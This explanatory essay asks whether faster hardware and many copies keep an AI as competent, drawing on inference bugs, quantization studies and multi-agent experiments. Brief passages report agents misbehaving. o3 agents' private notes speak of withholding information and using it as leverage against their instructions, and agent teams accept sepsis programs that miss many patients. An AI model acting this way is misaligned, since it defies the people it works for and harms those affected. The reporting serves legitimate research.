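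Grace suggests that one fast mind should generally do at least as well as a group of slower ones. A group must divide the task and spend time communicating, and it can't finish any single piece of work as quickly as the fast mind. A group of people benefits from varied knowledge and approaches, but Grace notes that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. Copies of the battery AI would start with less variety than a human team, which further strengthens the case for speed. Speed may be harder to obtain, though, since Turchin expected a much smaller gain from serial speed than from additional hardware.

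For the battery AI, speed would help with the electrolyte problem and with screening compounds, while copies would help only with screening. Neither would shorten a one-week laboratory test. If the best battery depends on a concept the AI can't form, the AI wouldn't find it even with more speed, more copies and unlimited time.

A slow group can seem faster if it prepares. Grace observes that when someone steals chewing gum from a shop, the company responds only as fast as the employee who sees it happen. The company used its greater intelligence earlier, perhaps over months, to design the procedures that put the employee there. A thousand copies of the battery AI could likewise work out in advance what to do if a test failed, and a single copy could then act on the plan at once.

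### The facts on which the views differ

The value of speed depends on how much important work is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments, factories or other people. A thousandfold speed-up would help a mathematician who needs only time to think more than it would help a battery chemist, unless simulations could replace most of the chemist's tests.

The value of adding copies depends on whether they have new ideas. One reader of the SlowCorp comparison feared that a thousand research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. The history of science doesn't settle this. A reader of Grace's notes estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Another, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy experiments had already been done and each new one was harder than the last. Both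 explanations fit the decline. Well-coordinated copies might avoid the problems of human organisations, but they would still face harder experiments.

The two views disagree most deeply about whether some problems are out of reach for a given algorithm, however fast it runs and however many copies there are. Researchers can test this on a small scale by giving an older model far more time and many more copies, then checking whether it solves problems that had required a newer one. If it catches up, speed and numbers can partly replace a better algorithm. If its results level off well below the newer model's, the battery AI will eventually need a better algorithm.

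All of this assumes that the battery AI is as good a chemist on its new chips as it was on the old ones.

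## Does the same program stay as competent on new hardware?

In April 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 models had got worse since launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a comment that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, that the company saw no way the models could have drifted. He said that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging model file and ran exactly the same software.

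The same reasoning suggests that a faster chip is safe for the battery AI, but only if the software stays the same as well as the file of weights. The file does nothing until software multiplies the weights, picks words from the results and sends each request to a machine. New hardware usually requires changing some of that software.

### How Claude got worse without new weights

In August and early September 2025, faults in the surrounding software lowered the quality of several Claude models. Anthropic was running Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs that overlapped in time.

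One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for a coming version of the model, which could take in a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word). From 5 August, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced work across its machines sent many more requests there, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

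Another bug corrupted the generated text. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, and an optimisation meant to speed up generation began giving high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by this bug or by the remaining one, which was in the step that chooses the next token.

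Claude writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token. The software then discards the least likely tokens and picks randomly from the rest. This requires sorting the probabilities, which is complicated because Anthropic spreads each model over dozens of chips. Claude calculated the probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the TPU's processors work natively in 32 bits. To save time, the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Two operations that should have identified the same token as most likely could then identify different ones, and sometimes the software discarded the most likely token.

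Anthropic had noticed dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a deeper bug. The software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly, and this method should have been inaccurate only about very unlikely ones. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), it returned completely wrong results. The same code worked correctly on an ordinary processor. On the TPU, the bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran just before or after it and whether a debugging tool was switched on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

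Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations and released them to a small group first. These checks missed the bugs partly because the benchmarks were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each bug also had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. User complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

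Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the other two changes and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, with a small loss of efficiency. It added a test for unexpected characters and promised more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on its live systems. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the software engineer Mike Hearn remarks that unit tests, which check one small component at a time, seem to have been absent. This criticism seems fair for the compiler bug. A test could feed known probabilities to the token-choosing code and check that it kept the most likely token, and Claude's ability to recover from mistakes would not affect the result. The test would still have to use one of the batch sizes that triggered the bug.

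### Changes made to save time

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex team ran evaluations on each type of hardware it used, found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and removed those machines. The report doesn't give the size or cause of the loss.

Some changes made for speed take away something the model was using. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes two such changes. The first came on 4 March, when the company lowered Claude Code's default thinking effort from high to medium because long pauses could make the program look frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

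The other change had no such tradeoff in its design. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming faster and cheaper. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code review missed the bug, as did several kinds of test. Opus 4.7 found it when Anthropic later gave the model the faulty code and enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6, one of the two models the bug had affected, did not. An AI that reviews its own speed-ups may therefore miss faults that a stronger model would catch.

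### Rounding and silent errors

The most faithful way to speed up an AI is to do the same arithmetic sooner, with the same order of operations and the same rounding. Real chips often don't do this because they split long sums differently, and with rounding, the order of addition can change the result. BF16, a 16-bit format widely used for language models, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If a chip rounds after every step, adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again, and so does adding another 1. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258.

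A difference this small changes the next token only when two candidates are almost tied, but a single changed token can change the rest of the answer. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran the same unmodified model on two machines, always taking the most likely token, and the texts diverged after a few hundred tokens. This can happen even on a single machine. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports that processing the last few tokens of a text five at a time, instead of one at a time, was enough to change the model's top choice at near-ties.

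A defective chip can also produce a wrong result without reporting a fault, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. Unlike a rounding error, a silent error can be any size. In BF16, flipping the last of the 16 bits that store 0.5 changes it by less than 1%, but flipping the top bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An enormous error may produce obvious gibberish, but a moderate one may change only a digit in a voltage reading.

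If the error damages a stored weight, it can affect every answer until the machine reloads the file. The AI can detect the damage by computing a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, and comparing it with the original's. An error in a passing calculation leaves no damaged file to check, so the AI would have to repeat the work on another chip, which doubles the computation, and then determine whether any difference between the results comes from a fault or from ordinary rounding. With a thousand times as many chips, it should expect about a thousand times as many silent errors in total, though no more per answer.

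### Speculative decoding

Some methods speed up a model and guarantee the same output probabilities, but not the same words. The main one is speculative decoding. A large model normally makes one pass through all its layers for each token and can't begin a token until it has the previous one. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which raises serial speed without a new chip.

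Kaplan explains that the rule for accepting guesses makes the method exact in theory. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the system accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q, in proportion to p − q.

Suppose the next word in the battery AI's report must be "lithium" or "sodium". The draft model proposes "lithium" 80% of the time and "sodium" 20%, while the large model would choose "lithium" 60% of the time and "sodium" 40%. The system accepts three out of four "lithium" proposals, so "lithium" appears 60% of the time. It accepts every "sodium" proposal (20%) and replaces every rejected "lithium" with "sodium" (another 20%), so "sodium" appears 40% of the time. These are exactly the large model's probabilities, so a poor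 draft model makes the system slower but doesn't make its answers worse.

The proof assumes perfect arithmetic. *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) tested Orthrus, a system in which a model drafts for itself, on 1,190 prompts with answers of up to 128 tokens. Only 45% of the answers matched the original model's word for word in BF16, compared with all of them in 32-bit arithmetic. The BF16 match rate was 88% for correcting English grammar but 11% for English poetry, where many continuations are about equally good. In one sentence about fluoride, the original model wrote "create damage" and the accelerated version wrote "cause damage". The paper reports no systematic loss on benchmarks of mathematics, programming and following instructions.

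*FACT* (2026), another paper on speculative decoding, compared single token choices made after identical text. In BF16, 128 of 12,800 choices differed, and in all of those cases the two leading tokens were tied or almost tied. Rounding therefore seems mostly to change the choice between tokens that the model rated about equally, which should do little harm to competence on short answers. Koziev and colleagues did not test long reasoning or tool use, where one different choice can change the steps that follow.

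Software bugs are a greater danger than rounding. When a server handles several requests together, it may accept five guesses for one request and only two for another, and the software must realign the requests before continuing. *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding* (2025) identifies two implementations that failed to reproduce the original model's output because they realigned the requests incorrectly.

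### Fewer bits per weight

Lowering the precision is a bigger change, because it alters the weights themselves. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. No theorem guarantees that the model's output will stay the same, so any loss of competence has to be measured.

Kaplan compared several ways of speeding up Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Another AI rated the answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale, and a program could also check some of the answers. Kaplan ran the original model twice to see how much its results varied by chance.

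| Version of the model | Change in rating | Maths problems solved, of 27 | Programs passing all tests, of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first run | – | 19 | 8 |
| Original, second run | −0.05 | 15 | 7 |
| Speculative decoding | +0.05 | 18 | 8 |
| 4-bit weights | +0.01 | 18 | 6 |
| 3-bit weights | −0.70 | 12 | 2 |
| First 15 of 28 layers only | −1.67 | 4 | 0 |

The 4-bit model scored within 0.3 points of the original, the smallest difference Kaplan considered important. The 3-bit model was clearly worse, losing about 0.1 points on simple arithmetic, 0.5 on English prose and 1.1 on the hardest problems. The same 3-bit method lowered the overall score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B by 1.8 points. A good result for one model or kind of task therefore doesn't reliably predict results for others.

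Even rounding to 4 bits can make a model less competent. *QATFactory* (2026) reports that rounding an 8-billion-parameter model to a 4-bit format after training cut its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 52.1% to 48.1%. When the model was trained with the 4-bit format already in place, the average was 50.8%. But this requires further training, so a battery AI that used it would undergo the kind of change it had tried to avoid.

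Short tests can miss most of the damage from lower precision. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) describes a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B that scored 96.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the original. On DeepSWE, where an agent makes about 150 tool calls per programming task, the 3-bit version solved only 63% as many tasks as the original. A small loss at each step is enough to explain such a gap. If lower precision adds a 0.3% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 150 steps, and the steps are independent, the agent will finish only about 64% as many tasks.

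Kim's own 3-bit version solved 47 of the 113 tasks, against 44 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To make this version, Kim measured rounding damage on the tokens the agent writes during long sessions instead of on ordinary web text. Three bits can therefore be enough for this model if the rounding method suits the work. Kim's 2-bit version solved only 33 tasks.

### Comparing the new system with the old

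These cases show that an unchanged algorithm can lose competence. But the battery AI can check for this more easily than it can judge a new algorithm, because the old system still exists and the new one should behave the same way. It can ask both systems the same question about electrolytes and look for differences, without having to work out whether an unfamiliar answer is an improvement. This works even if nobody knows the right answer.

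The AI could start by running both systems in 32-bit arithmetic, where they should usually produce the same text. A mismatch would suggest a software bug. At the lower precision used in practice, it would have to compare the quality of the answers instead.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends making this comparison question by question. Suppose the old system answers 800 of 1,000 chemistry questions correctly and the new one answers 785. Judging by the totals alone, the gap could easily be chance. But the new system might have lost 20 answers that the old one had right and gained only 5 that the old one had wrong. If the hardware made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a split at least this bad would occur about once in 500 tests. A thousand questions can therefore reveal a small loss, whereas Turchin's chess programmer needed more than 10,000 games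 to confirm a small gain.

Kaplan used speculative decoding as another control. It should leave quality unchanged, so any loss points to a fault in the software or the test. Kaplan found two defects this way while developing the study. Llama also did slightly worse with speculative decoding, mostly on the hardest problems, and Kaplan couldn't explain why.

If the new system does worse, the AI can go back to the old chips, much as Anthropic reversed its faulty changes, but this doesn't undo decisions made in the meantime. Anthropic's routing bug lasted about a month before the company began deploying a fix. In that time, an AI running a thousand times as fast as now would do as much work as it now does in about 80 years.

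### Rare faults and very long runs

If a fault spoils one answer in 10,000, a test with 220 prompts has about a 2% chance of triggering it. The AI would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance. Even that many won't trigger a fault that requires conditions the test never creates. The compiler bug depended on batch size and neighbouring operations, and Claude Code's memory loss began only after an hour of inactivity. Tests on the live system, under its normal load, are more likely to include such conditions.

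A final score can also hide frequent errors. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents handle simulated customer-service requests. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, solved 66.7% of the telecom cases at full precision and 65.4% with 4-bit weights, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The full-precision model had also used nearly all the wrong names. The score barely moved because the benchmark allowed ten failed calls per case. With a limit of two, the gap grew from 1.3 points to 16.7.

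Only one of the ten model-task combinations tested showed such a large hidden gap, so this may be unusual. Errors could do more damage in a battery laboratory than on the benchmark, though, since one wrong instruction might ruin a week's test. The AI should compare intermediate errors as well as final results.

Very long runs are harder still, because the old system may be too slow to repeat them. If the new chips are 100 times as fast, a run that takes them a week would take the old ones nearly two years. The old system could still check the run in pieces, examining many steps of the full record at once, just as a large model checks a draft faster than it could write one. This would show where the old system would probably have chosen differently, but not which differences mattered. In earlier work, Kaplan found that Qwen2.5-7B was almost equally confident about its digits and its punctuation,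 but swapping in a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome for 23% of the digits and only 3% of the punctuation marks.

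## Does a group of copies stay as reliable as one?

Suppose the battery AI has tested its new chips and works as well on them as on the old ones. It then starts a thousand copies, each as good a chemist as the original. The copies still have to divide the work, pass on results and settle disagreements. If they do this badly, the group may do worse than one copy would, even though nothing is wrong with any of them.

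Copies that never interact avoid those problems, but they tend to make the same errors. If a thousand copies each report on a different compound, the average report is as good as one from a single copy. A flaw in how the battery AI reads voltage curves, though, would affect all thousand reports, whereas a thousand human chemists would misread different results.

### How many opinions a group is worth

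Copies of an AI make overlapping errors, so a majority vote among them on the same question is less reliable than it would be if their errors were independent. With independent errors, a vote among eleven copies that are each right 80% of the time would give the right answer almost 99% of the time.

The correlation between two copies' errors, written ρ, measures this overlap. It is 0 if one copy's errors reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if the two always fail together. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula from survey statistics to convert n correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

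effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If each opinion has variance σ², the average of m independent opinions has variance σ²/m, and the average of n opinions with pairwise correlation ρ has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

At ρ = 0.1, ten copies count as about five independent opinions, a hundred as about nine, and a million as about ten. The equivalent number of independent opinions never exceeds 1/ρ, however many copies the AI adds.

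How often a vote is right depends on both the effective number and how the errors are spread across questions. Suppose the battery AI faces 100 questions, and each copy is right 95% of the time on 80 of them and 20% of the time on the other 20. One copy averages 80 right answers. A million voting copies get the 80 easier questions right and the 20 harder ones wrong, so they also score 80. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that shared causes of error permanently limit what voting can achieve if and only if they can make the voters wrong more often than right.

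Language models can be very consistent across runs. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to stand in for voters and ran each model five times. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not significantly change the error for the worst-represented group.

Mixing in different models should help, but a different model is not a copy, and the AI would have to test it as it would any new algorithm. The benefit may also be small. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers agents that are right 80% of the time and whose errors are as correlated as those measured between different families of models. Even a majority vote among infinitely many of them would lower the 20% error rate only to between 4% and 18%. *Correlated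 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

Checking answers can achieve more than voting on them. Aksu shows that a checker's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the rate at which the checker accepts right answers, divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If a copy is right 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones raises them to 36 to 1, or about 97%. This assumes the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the first copy's. A second copy with the same misconception might accept a wrong answer as readily as a right one, and its check would add nothing. That misconception wouldn't change the result of a laboratory test, so the battery AI would often gain more from one test than from another thousand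 opinions.

### When copies work together

Discussion can make copies even more alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna had 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B answer questions separately, then revise their answers twice after seeing all the other copies' answers. On hard arithmetic problems, the group's final answers were about as varied as 1.8 independent ones, compared with about 6 when each copy reconsidered only its own answer. On hard multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before the debate began, and afterwards their answers were about as varied as 1.2 independent ones. Accuracy improved during debates, but it improved nearly as much when copies reconsidered only their own answers.

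*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of one to eight agents. The agents ran on the same model but had different personalities and areas of expertise. They spoke in turn for three rounds, then one wrote the final answer. With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy in abstract algebra rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. The researchers had padded the text to a fixed length, so longer conversations alone don't explain the fall.

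These results are only suggestive. Each percentage comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the rise amounts to six answers and the fall to four. Llama-3.1-70B had a larger drop on logical reasoning, of 27 percentage points between one agent and eight. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may coordinate better.

The kind of task seems to matter more than the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. The groups either had a coordinator, debated as equals, did both, or worked separately before a program joined their answers. The table gives the change in average success rate relative to a single agent.

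| Task | Worst kind of group | Best kind of group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web browsing | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Computer administration by typed commands | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One could study the news, another the company's filings and another its operations, and groups with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A coordinated group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, then used much of its computing on messages. The same difference could appear in the battery AI's work, with copies helping more in screening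 compounds than in working through the thousand steps on the electrolyte.

Kim and colleagues gave groups and single agents the same total amount of computing, so each member of a group had less than a single agent did. An AI that adds copies on extra hardware wouldn't have to split a fixed budget, so it would probably do better than the groups in their study.

Copies can also interfere with one another by making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between services with limited capacity. Agents with the same information made clashing choices and left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the waste, but giving all nine the same number was much less effective. In the battery laboratory, nine copies might all reserve the same furnace because each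 had correctly concluded that it was free.

### Doubling the number of agents

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested cooperation under very easy conditions. Ten agents running the same model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, many of them held by other agents. Sharing was free, and every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple scripted policy completed 204 tasks, Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 161, and OpenAI's o3 completed only 34.

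The o3 agents were capable of the work, since they completed 194 tasks when the software automatically answered every request for information. In ordinary runs, about 39% of their private notes contained language about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting their own tasks first. Despite their instructions, they behaved rather like the rivals with self-referring goals that Salib described. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled their output.

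The researchers then doubled the number of agents to 20. The scripted policy completed 400 tasks, so it was possible to double output in this environment, but most models fell short of doubling theirs.

| Model | Tasks with 10 agents | Tasks with 20 agents | Change per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 293 | −9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | −23% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | −9% |
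| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | −52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | −19% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 108 | −13% |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | +7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 | +14% |

DeepSeek-R1's results varied widely between runs, so its true loss may be much smaller or larger. Output per agent rose only for the two models that had done worst with ten agents. For the others, adding copies usually raised total output but lowered output per agent. That may be acceptable if copies are cheap to run, but a group that completes more tasks can still neglect something important.

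### Work that nobody takes on

People are often slower to help a stranger when they are in a crowd than when they are alone, because each can leave it to the others, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar in teams of AI agents. They compared one agent with a team of nine on the same model, in which a manager divided a programming job among eight coders. They repeated most setups about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

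In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% of the cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both requirements and had to decide how much safety to give up.

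With three of the models, teams wrote programs that caught far fewer sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 points lower for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gap was 5 points or less. The teams' programs were also cheaper to use, so bad programming does not fully explain the missed cases. The teams settled on a balance between cost and cases caught that a single copy of the same model would usually not have chosen.

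Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did each of these things less often than single agents. Across all the models, differences in the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the safety gap. Each coder tended to finish its own module and leave the rest alone. That is sensible when another agent is looking after the whole system, but often no agent was doing so.

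The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety still left teams behind single agents.

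Teams also did worse on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well than in the first task, and Opus 4.6 teams still fell 8 points short with the combined remedy.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person. The battery AI's copies are in an easier situation because they need not compete on behalf of different users. In one setting, agents working for different researchers shared a limited computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% when a single agent served everyone. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from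 66% to 10%.

Some of the failures had little to do with conflicting goals. When personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, one user's special request was almost always sent to the agent placing the order. But in only 47% to 67% of cases did that agent have the message in view when it placed the order. The researchers reran failed attempts with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in an ordinary rerun. Copies with a shared goal could make the same mistake, and this software would help them too.

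### Testing the organisation

Adding copies doesn't change the algorithm, but it creates an organisation with its own ways of dividing work, passing messages and assigning responsibility. Tests of a single copy don't reliably predict how well that organisation will work. On Srinivasan and colleagues' two programming tasks, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on one and the smallest on the other. The battery AI therefore has to test its group separately, on the work the group will do.

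A supporter of copying can reply that testing a group is still much easier than testing a rewrite. The AI can start with five copies and compare their work with one copy's. If the group does badly, the AI can shut down the extra copies, leaving the original unchanged. Most of the remedies that worked were also changes to instructions, permissions or the surrounding software, which are easy to reverse. I think this reply is right about small groups, provided that the AI can reliably stop its copies and catches bad decisions before they do lasting damage.

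Evidence from small tests is less convincing for very large groups, because it doesn't always predict what happens at larger sizes. Bertalanič and Fortuna used groups of up to five agents to predict how varied the answers of up to 30 would be, with an average error of 12% or less, but variety is only one part of reliability. Kim and colleagues could usually predict which kind of organisation would do best, but were much worse at predicting success rates on unfamiliar kinds of task.

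Other trends reverse or break down as groups grow. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had 1 to 32 agents build web applications. The amount of text processed per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. If the test had stopped at eight, efficiency would have seemed to keep improving with group size. In Paliskara and colleagues' computing-budget experiment, adding a team lead told to put the most valuable jobs first made teams of 4 and 8 better than a single agent serving everyone, but this advantage disappeared at 16.

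Even 30 agents are very few compared with the millions in some takeoff scenarios. Ten copies form 45 possible pairs, while a million form about 500 billion, so copies in a large group have many more opportunities to mislead or obstruct one another. The AI could repeatedly double its group, checking each size against the one before, and would reach a million copies after 20 doublings. But the last tests would take a lot of computing. Repeating a million-copy trial 30 times, the number of repeats Srinivasan and colleagues used, would take as much as running 30 million copies once.

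An easier approach is to keep the groups small. The battery AI could run 100,000 separate teams of ten, a size it can test thoroughly, and give each team its own compounds. This would prevent many of the failures that appear only in large groups, though something would still have to combine 100,000 sets of results. It would not prevent shared errors, since every team would misread the same voltage curves.

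## What running faster adds, and what it has to wait for

A single fast instance has no copies to coordinate with, so it avoids the unread messages and unclaimed responsibilities that can make a group of copies perform worse than one copy. If all the work is thinking, it can also do whatever the copies could have done.

### Taking turns

Ten copies of the battery AI could each spend a ten-hour day on a different family of compounds. One instance running ten times as fast could do the same amount of thinking by spending an hour on each family. It would have to keep ten sets of notes, but it could apply what it learned about the first family to the tenth without sending any messages.

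Ten copies can't match the fast instance on the electrolyte problem, because its thousand steps have to be done in order. If each step takes a minute at normal speed, the copies need almost 17 hours, and the fast instance needs an hour and 40 minutes.

In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace raised the exception of a group whose members know different things. Neither a single fast mind nor its exact copies can try an approach that would never occur to that mind.

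### Amdahl's law

Most projects involve some waiting as well as thinking. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a job that stays slow limits the benefit of speeding up the rest. If p is the share of the original time that faster thinking can shorten, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a battery project takes 100 days, 80 spent thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the 80 days to 0.8, so the project takes 20.8 days and goes 4.8 times faster. Even instant thinking would leave the 20 days of waiting, so faster thinking can't make the project more than 5 times faster.

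| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a recent example, a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times as fast as usual on Cerebras chips. According to Cerebras (2026), the weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings are the same as in the standard service, so this is close to a pure gain in serial speed. Cerebras tested both versions on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional work such as legal and financial documents, and the fast version completed the tasks 5.6 times as fast.

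If the model ran 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time was spent on things other than generating text, such as running tools. Even an infinitely fast model would then finish these tasks less than 9 times as fast. The 12% may be an overestimate, since the model probably didn't always reach its top speed.

### Using thought to reduce the waiting

Amdahl's law assumes the amount of waiting is fixed, but a fast mind can use some of its extra thinking to reduce it. If the battery AI thinks 100 times faster and its better plans also halve the experimental time, the project takes 10.8 days, which is about 9 times faster. If simulations that take almost no time replace nine-tenths of the experiments instead, the project takes 2.8 days, which is about 36 times faster. The simulations are only useful if they are accurate.

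Forethought asked the five AI researchers it interviewed how much several such improvements would speed up the experimental part of a project, and their answers varied greatly.

| Researcher | No experiment has bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments wherever possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs |
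| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 1.05 times | 1.1 to 1.15 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |

One researcher argued that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value. If so, choosing better could help a lot. Small experiments can also mislead. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers worked with GPT-3, but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

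The researchers also estimated how long one of their own past projects would have taken with 30 copies of everyone, all thinking 30 times as fast. One said an eight-month project would have taken three or four weeks, and possibly only two to seven days. Another expected a tenfold speed-up, and a third only about 1.5 times. If the whole gain came from faster thinking, the tenfold estimate would mean about 7% of the original time was spent waiting, and the lowest estimate about two-thirds. The researchers may therefore disagree more about how much of their work is waiting, and how much of that waiting they could avoid, than about the value of speed.

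### AI research, chips, laboratories and mathematics

Some of the waiting in AI research is hard to avoid because each training step adjusts the weights that the previous step produced. A run of 200,000 steps at five seconds each takes about 12 days, however fast the researchers think. To the staff of the imaginary AutomatedCorp, who work 50 times as fast as people, that wait would feel like more than a year and a half. More chips let each step use more data, but beyond a certain point the extra data per step hardly reduces the number of steps needed.

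Faster models help more when the experiment consists of running a model. OpenAI reports that its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and it expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in a working day. Reinforcement learning also benefits, because a model has to write out its attempts at a task before training can reinforce the successful ones. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed to work that needs little computing, such as finding better prompts and building better software around a model.

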